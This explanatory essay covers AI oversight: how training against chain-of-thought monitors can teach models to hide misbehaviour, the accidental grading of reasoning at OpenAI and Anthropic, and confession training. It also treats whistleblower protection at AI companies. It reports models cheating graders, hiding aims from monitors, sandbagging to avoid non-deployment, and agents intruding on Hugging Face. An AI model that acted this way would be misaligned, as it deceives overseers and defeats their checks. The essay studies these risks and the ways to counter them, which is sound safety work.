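Monitoring a model doesn't change its habits, because these depend on its weights, the numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A worker, by contrast, may behave differently the same afternoon they learn of a new camera. An agent may still act differently if its input suggests that someone is watching, but that response also comes from earlier training.

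Training on what the monitor finds, however, can teach a model to hide misbehaviour, even if neither the model nor anyone training it intends to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If flagged attempts lose points, the model can score better by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't flag. Training favours whichever change is easier to learn.

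A fall in the number of flags can mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better, just as a fall in recorded injuries can mean that work is safer or that fewer injuries are reported. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,250 attempts and the monitor recognises 80 per cent of them, giving 1,000 flags. After training against the monitor, there are only 100 flags. The model may now misbehave in 125 attempts, with the monitor still recognising 80 per cent, or in 1,000 attempts, with the monitor recognising only 10 per cent.

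OpenAI's research of March 2025 found that penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. Developers therefore try to keep monitors out of training rewards. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz explains that developers should train a model on its results and never on the evidence they use to detect misbehaviour. They can still act on what a monitor shows them. For example, if the reasoning reveals that a model is cheating on a task, they can fix the task so that cheating no longer earns a reward.

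This restraint means that a developer who sees a model planning to cheat has to leave the plan unpunished and repair the task instead, which takes more work than lowering the model's score. The argument for accepting this is that a monitor kept out of the reward remains useful as a check on everything else in training, including mistakes that nobody has found yet.

Even then, developers can still select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses, because they tend to keep changing a model until the alerts stop. Suppose that, of 100 changes they might try, 10 would end the misbehaviour, two would only hide it from the monitor, and 88 would leave it visible. A team that tries changes at random and stops when the alerts do has a one-in-six chance of ending up with hidden misbehaviour. This selection is much weaker than when the monitor's output is part of the training reward, since a team might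 try a dozen changes while the reward is applied to millions of attempts. But its effect adds up over many rounds. Mowshowitz warns that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they patch each failure as it appears without looking for the underlying problem.

### The reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI graders that helped to set rewards had been able to read models' visible reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, which broke the company's own rule. OpenAI discovered this by running a new system for detecting such grading on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

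OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. It showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an assessment of its own. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes three kinds of evidence:

- Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores. Graders that could read it agreed with those that couldn't about as often as two slightly reworded versions of the same grader agreed with each other.
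- A general measure of how well monitors could detect things from the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the measure. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose, and various amounts of this training failed to change the features of the reasoning that it examined. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

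Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and estimated that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern raised by the accident. The remaining concern is about a change too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it only in those cases. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetical slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning the aim without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the general measure would stay the same.

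Even a small share of a leading model's training can involve many tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. The reviewer supposes a training run of ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of the run, and it swayed them 1 per cent of the time, they would have put pressure on 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out an effect of that size. Companies keep the scale of their training secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether even a small share of it exceeds what the experiments covered.

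The reviewer thinks it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3 per cent, that the accident taught models to leave misaligned aims or other worrying thoughts out of their reasoning. Even if it did, the reasoning would probably reveal a harmful action in progress. Like the warehouse with cameras, OpenAI would then learn of most harmful acts but miss the early warnings, in this case signs of what a model was inclined to do.

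Much of this assessment depends on trusting OpenAI, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The company added important information to its account after the reviewer asked for it, which is a good reason to show drafts to outsiders. But the reviewer says the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Graders could see the reasoning in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well-behaved current models are. Researchers might miss misconduct, or mistake it for confusion because the reasoning looked innocent. Later models trained on these models' reasoning could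 inherit the problem. Anthropic's safety case was less affected than it might have been, because its risk report relied little on visible reasoning.

Visible reasoning may become less useful even if a company never repeats the mistake. Redwood Research notes that rewarding good final answers can also change the reasoning, and that training on text from earlier models may pass on their habits. The reviewer suspects that both could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns critics and companies against focusing only on the grading.

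In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text before reinforcement learning begins tend to do better without written reasoning, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning. Both trends can occur without anyone punishing a model for what it writes, though OpenAI calls both measures imperfect guides to whether a monitor would work.

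### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried asking models to report on themselves. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model received a further instruction to write a confession, a separate report on its answer. It had to list every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, judge whether the answer had followed each, and point out any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

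During training, the model received separate rewards for its answer and its confession. The answer's reward depended on the usual qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A different AI judge scored the confession for honesty alone, and that score did not affect the answer's reward. A model that had cheated could therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

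An invented example shows why the separation matters. A model has earned 10 points for an answer by cheating. It earns another 10 if the judge accepts its confession. The judge accepts 90 per cent of honest admissions and 50 per cent of false denials.

| Scheme | Average total if the model admits cheating | Average total if it denies cheating |
|---|---|---|
| An admission forfeits the answer's reward | 9 | 15 |
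| Separate rewards | 19 | 15 |

If the model loses its 10 points by admitting the offence, training will favour denial. If honesty is rewarded separately, the model keeps the 10 points whether it admits or denies the offence. Training then favours admission as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial, so the judge doesn't have to be very good.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this condition will usually hold. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10 per cent chance of writing a program that properly passes the tests and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to earn a high score. Confessing is much easier than solving the problem, because the model can point to where it cheated. The judge's work is also easier, because it only has to check the fault identified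 in the confession rather than search the whole answer for faults. Deliberate and serious cheating should be the easiest to prove.

### Results and failures

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model against a judge that was easy to fool. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The model's confessions meanwhile became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. Eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

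Across a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of its answers. That is a share of all answers, so the proportion of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. The proportion would be about 9 per cent if half the answers broke instructions, but 44 per cent if only a tenth did.

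Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions were already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, rather than that it was unsure.

One test, designed to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), showed an apparent decline. It told the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline. The omission is still a significant weakness, because a developer could see the wrong answers on the score sheet and needs the confession mainly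 to learn why the model gave them.

OpenAI says that almost all other missed confessions came from real confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, like the nurse who unknowingly hung the wrong bag of fluid. A small replication on the blog abhishuoza, with a model of around 8 billion parameters, also found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. The model's confessions became more honest with training and mostly stayed honest when instructions pushed it towards dishonesty, but not under an explicit attempt to override its safeguards.

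A confession may also leave out a problem that nobody anticipated, because its fixed structure directs the model only to instructions it should have followed. Visible reasoning might show such a problem by chance. In a preliminary comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the reasoning or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of the tests concerned whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, which is not quite what confessions are for.

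Confessions have an important advantage if reasoning becomes harder to read, because they still worked in tests where the model wrote no reasoning before its answer. The same model gives both the answer and the confession, so when it confesses it may be able to draw on internal information that never appeared in the text. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this helps.

The argument that truth is easier than lying is strongest when the model admits a fault. A judge can check an admission by looking at the fault, but to check a claim that nothing went wrong, it may have to examine the entire answer, the difficult job confessions were supposed to avoid. A model could also admit to something trivial and leave out something serious, as some polluters who disclosed paperwork errors may have done. Today's models may be poor at predicting which false statements a judge will accept,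 but if later models are good at it, separate rewards alone won't make honesty the better strategy.

OpenAI describes the work as a limited-scale proof of concept. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer to a task, so developers could ask for confessions throughout ordinary training as well as in special safety tests. Models would then be less likely to learn to be honest only in situations that look like tests. Developers would also find out whether the method still works when training is much longer.

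### How confessions differ from immunity

Confessions resemble the limited immunity that American aviation offers, because in both cases one party receives the report and another imposes the penalty. Barak and colleagues compare their method to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can turn itself in, except that the model keeps its reward for the original misbehaviour.

Despite this likeness, immunity and training produce reports in different ways. Immunity changes a decision, as when a pilot who fears a penalty trusts the FAA's promise and chooses to report. Training makes honest confessions more common by rewarding them, whether or not the model has anything like fear or understands that it has been promised something. OpenAI therefore doesn't need to win a model's trust as the FAA had to win pilots' trust, and a single betrayal would not frighten other models into silence as the Dutch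 prosecution appeared to frighten controllers.

But a developer can undo the separation without breaking any promise. If it later uses confessions to decide which answers to penalise, admitting a fault will again reduce the model's reward, and training may begin to favour denial. Developers will be tempted to do this because they want to train away the faults that models admit. Using confessions to find faulty tasks and graders is safer, as it is with visible reasoning, though repeated fixes would still put some pressure on the model to admit fewer faults.

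The two schemes also suit different offences. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, whereas OpenAI's method should work best on deliberate misbehaviour, which a model can most easily identify and prove, and works worst on honest mistakes. Letting a model keep the reward it earned by cheating doesn't increase its incentive to cheat, because the reward for confessing never counts towards the answer, but it doesn't remove that incentive either. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

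## Does watching and disciplining staff silence whistleblowers at AI companies?

Developers can train a model to report its faults, but the staff who build it may lose their jobs or shares for what they disclose. Staff also know things that aren't in any agent's log, such as why a manager decided to skip a test.

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected danger or wrongdoing to people inside or outside the organisation. AI companies have good reasons to watch who opens secret files and who sends them out, but a security team that can trace a leak can often also identify who raised a concern. Researchers have studied internal hotlines in some depth, but there is much less evidence on whether people disclose less when their employer can read their messages.

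### What a busy hotline usually means

Many companies let employees report misconduct through a hotline or an online form. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured how many reports each company received, how much information the reports contained and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer serious lawsuits.

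The two researchers give the size of the difference in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the study covering over 900 companies. These figures compare companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one busier than five in six:

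| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Companies with more internal reports did not face more lawsuits, as they should have if the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct. Stubben and Welch conclude that the number mostly reflects how willing people are to report, and that managers use the reports to deal with problems early. Edmondson explained the reports from her hospital wards in much the same way. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings also used their internal reporting systems less. Companies with more internal reports did not have more reports to regulators, so a company that encourages internal reporting need not expect more people to report outside it.

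The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies with more reports were also older, more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed, so they may have been sued less anyway. A company can also avoid lawsuits by settling complaints quietly, without reducing misconduct. The differences are modest, and the data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. The hotlines dealt with matters such as theft and harassment, which courts know how to handle, whereas a dangerous AI model may break no law and lead to no lawsuit until it has done great harm.

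Some details in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) are still useful for AI companies. The researchers say that second-hand reports did more, on average, to help companies avoid lawsuits and fines than first-hand ones. People tend to report their own small grievances first-hand, while second-hand reports more often concern serious misconduct by someone else. Reports with few details were also valuable, because some people want to find out whether they can trust the listener before they say more. 71.5 per cent of reporters gave their names, so most were relying on the company's good faith rather than on anonymity.

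Some managers still see reports as a failure. In a 2018 article that NAVEX Global reposted, the researchers write that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which is easy to achieve if staff don't know about the hotline or are afraid to use it. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 per cent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* names fear of retaliation and moral reluctance as the main obstacles to reporting. Researchers can ask people about this fear more easily than they can measure retaliation, because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Weak follow-up on reports may also be a problem. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, tested reporting systems in which the organisation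 punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper describes as usual in practice. It warns that such a system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

### When monitoring exposes the person who reports

The cameras on Australian fishing boats encouraged honest logbooks because they could show what a skipper had left out. Monitoring employees' messages discourages honest reporting. It can identify someone who passes on a concern but not someone who keeps one to themselves, so it adds risk only to reporting.

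An employee who weighs up the personal risk will disclose a danger if

value of disclosing it > chance of being identified and punished × loss if punished

The value of speaking up includes the employee's sense of duty and the hope that someone will deal with the danger. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares at stake and would give up $200,000 to have a dangerous test stopped. If speaking up carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the shares, the expected loss is $100,000, so the employee speaks up. If the company starts searching phones and the chance rises to 25 per cent, the expected loss rises to $500,000, so the employee stays quiet.

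Reporting anonymously makes a whistleblower less likely to be identified, but not by much in a small team. If only five people know that a manager skipped a test, all five become suspects when someone reports it, even if the company doesn't monitor its staff.

Monitoring could also change where people report. Someone who can no longer talk safely to an outsider may use the company's hotline instead, as the company would want. But if they think the company watches the hotline too, they may say nothing or go to a journalist.

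### Why AI companies watch their staff

A model's weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The company still has the original and the thief won't report the copying, so the company may not notice the theft without monitoring.

Well-meant disclosures can also do harm. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the agents that reached Hugging Face had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. An engineer who published details of the vulnerability before anyone had fixed it could have helped others break in.

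Leaks can set back safety work. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, deny being the source. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

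A company can guard its model weights without reading anyone's messages. The weights of a leading model are very large, so a limit on how much data can leave the company's systems would stop or slow a thief but barely affect someone sending an email. Anthropic described such limits when it tightened its security in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. But a password or an idea for a new training method fits in a single message, so a company has to protect those by restricting who knows them or looking at what people send.

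Searching for suspicious contacts mostly finds innocent people. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are leaking secrets, and 100 others talk to outside safety groups over encrypted apps as a proper part of their work. A search for such conversations flags four of the leakers and half of those 100. Of the 54 people flagged, 50 have done nothing wrong, but they may have to explain themselves to a security team, and their colleagues will hear about it.

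### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

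OpenAI says it dismissed them for a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

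The company told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the three's recommendations about outside assessors and monitoring.

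The researchers published their letter on 8 October, addressed to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter and in posts on X, they disputed the reasons they said OpenAI had given them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood |
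| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, without saying what he had done wrong or when. Balesni had been working on agreements between companies to keep models easy to monitor. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and kept his managers informed. Wang's inbox mixed the executive's emails with her own. She says that when she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove the access. If her account is right, the company punished her for an honest mistake she had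 reported herself, and a just culture is meant to prevent such punishment.

More came out later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

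Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who worry about hackers use them routinely. Their deletion also removes any evidence that might have cleared the sender. OpenAI could reasonably object to employees discussing a sensitive investigation in messages that nobody could check afterwards. But that would be a reason to have a rule about which apps to use, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI had one.

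### What OpenAI has not made public

OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. It is also unknown what prompted the investigation, whether anyone warned the researchers after the first alleged violation, or whether they agreed to have their phones checked.

The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information but had not worked out how it applied to an outside investigator with access to internal records. The written policies in force in August and September would resolve much of this disagreement.

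Companies usually keep the reasons for a dismissal private, partly to protect the employee. That justification is weaker here because Balesni has invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo. The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

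Neither side's account quite fits the lawmakers' description of the three as "apparent whistleblowers". OpenAI says the three mishandled information, and they say they were doing their assigned work with outside experts. A law that protected only whistleblowers might therefore not protect them, even if everything in their letter is true.

### Have other employees gone quiet?

The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether their own conduct is safe, so cautious employees will avoid anything similar, including conversations that OpenAI permits. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone "is left guessing where the line is".

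The evidence that this has happened is thin. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who say that former colleagues are afraid to speak, but who no longer work there and have an obvious interest in the dispute. Before the dismissals, 394 employees had shown they were willing to disagree with the company by signing a petition in support of "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

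OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each month before and after October. A fall could mean there was less to report, but that explanation would be unlikely if the number suddenly halved, as Dutch controllers' reports did after the prosecution.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in mid-November it named METR as one of four organisations whose assessors would work inside the company. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not want to get rid of outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show whether employees feel free to talk to the assessors.

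Employees can also speak up and have no effect. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter.

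Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitors flagged the intrusion more than 30 hours ahead when OpenAI replayed it to them. The employees had warned of a general weakness months ahead, although they could not have predicted that particular attack. Better monitoring might have stopped the agents in July, and OpenAI might have had that monitoring before the test began if it had acted on the employees' warning.

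### The agreements of 2024

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on a safety team, and the other, Pavel Izmailov, had spent time on one. It was not clear at the time what they were accused of leaking.

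That year OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down after press coverage.

Such an agreement can silence people without any monitoring, because a company doesn't need to search anyone's phone to find out about public criticism. Public critics are almost certain to be identified, so the deterrent depends only on how much they would lose. The agreement affects former employees, who have no job to lose and might otherwise be the freest to speak.

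In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to The Verge, they asked companies to:

- stop creating and enforcing non-disparagement clauses;
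- set up a process for raising concerns that is verifiably anonymous;
- let current and former employees take concerns to the public; and
- not retaliate against people who do.

Six signatories stayed anonymous. Around the same time, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes a letter in which five senators asked the company whether its agreements stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators.

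Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a subtler pressure, a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the company could lose some warnings without disciplining anyone.

### Which disclosures the law protects

California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to report serious incidents, also protects some of their employees from retaliation. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that it covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects them when they use that channel or report to the state or federal government, if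 they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

These limits exclude many people who might notice something wrong. An engineer who maintains the computers, or a recruiter who hears that a test was skipped, probably wouldn't count as responsible for assessing risk. Yet Welch and Stubben found second-hand reports especially useful. Employees must also judge whether an unprecedented accident could be bad enough to meet the catastrophic-risk threshold. Someone who warned in June that agents might break into another company could have struggled to argue that this risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

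Disclosures to outside experts are another gap. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so a conversation with either is not a report to the government. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

The EU has broader rules. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, a 2019 directive requires all organisations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels and policies to protect the people who use them. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened its own channel for insiders who suspect a breach of the AI Act.

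The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies, and most states protect only people who report illegal conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections. None of these proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them on 20 August.

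Grassley's proposal is broader than California's law in several ways:

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees, plus contractors in the defence bill version |
| What danger | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | "Substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
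| Reported to whom | The company's anonymous channel, or state or federal government | Internal and external recipients |

Federal law has applied the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The proposal would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

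Even a strong law acts only after an employer has dismissed someone. That person then has to show why, using evidence that the employer mostly controls. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former coworkers know it.

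### Assessors inside the company

If outside experts work inside an AI company, employees can talk to them without taking information outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, following Anthropic. Lawmakers removed SB 53's requirement for outside audits before passing it, so developers can largely set the terms of that access themselves.

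Anthropic has given six METR staff employee-like access, an arrangement it described on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It compares the staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

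An AI company can reasonably redact the details of an unfixed security flaw from a report, but it could call almost anything internal confidential. To guard against overuse, assessors could state how many passages the company removed and the general reason for each, so that readers know whether they are missing a few technical details or a large share of the findings.

METR and the other outside assessors are less independent than bank examiners. An examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the results. The assessors have access because the companies agreed to it. Those who hope to keep that access have a reason to be tactful, and the agreed scope can exclude awkward questions, as it did when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

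An assessor's right to publish also does little to protect the employee who told the assessor where to look. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak over how he spoke to METR, which he says is the reason it gave him, then his official role as METR's contact did not protect him. Employees need a written promise that they may tell assessors anything relevant to safety, including confidential information, and that the company won't discipline them for it. Assessors would have to keep that information confidential.

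Employees also need a way to meet assessors without drawing attention. If only people with something to report ask for a meeting, a calendar entry is enough to identify them. Assessors could instead interview a random selection of staff every month. If they spoke to 50 people and one raised a serious concern, the company would have 50 possible sources. Random selection gave similar protection to Australian skippers who reported dolphins.

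### Keeping security logs away from people's concerns

A company can investigate theft and protect people who raise concerns if different staff handle the two tasks. Airlines already do something similar with flight data by letting only a gatekeeper link a recording to a pilot's name. In an AI company, the security team would keep the records of who opened which files, and a separate office would receive concerns. Neither could search the other's records.

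The drawback is that each office may have only part of the information needed to recognize a threat. If an employee reports that a colleague is copying model weights, the security team needs to know within minutes. The office receiving concerns would have to pass on urgent reports without the reporter's name, but in a small team the details might identify the reporter anyway.

An outside firm could run the reporting channel on its own computers, so that the company's logs would not show who had used it. But the firm would hold sensitive information about several AI companies, which would make it a target for thieves. It would also need a way to send questions to anonymous reporters, because people who give few details at first may later have the most to say.

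The company could require its security team to get approval before searching an employee's messages or phone. The approval would come from someone outside the employee's chain of command, such as a lawyer who answers to the board, and the request would state what the team suspected and what it wanted to search. A thief could use the delay, but the company could limit the damage by cutting off the suspect's access to secret files at once and waiting for approval before reading any messages. This would interrupt an innocent employee's work for a few days but protect their privacy.

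The same independent person could review any plan to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern or who works with outside assessors. The reviewer would ask whether the company had made the rule clear and whether it would dismiss another employee for the same breach. But an employee who had leaked secrets might then raise a concern to avoid being dismissed. The FAA handles a similar problem by refusing leniency for deliberate violations, and an AI company could do the same.

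A reviewer would still have to decide what was deliberate, and would need to see the evidence to do so. If the company could withhold the evidence as secret, the review would protect nobody. If it had to share the evidence, the reviewer would learn the company's secrets, and the company would have to monitor the reviewer too.
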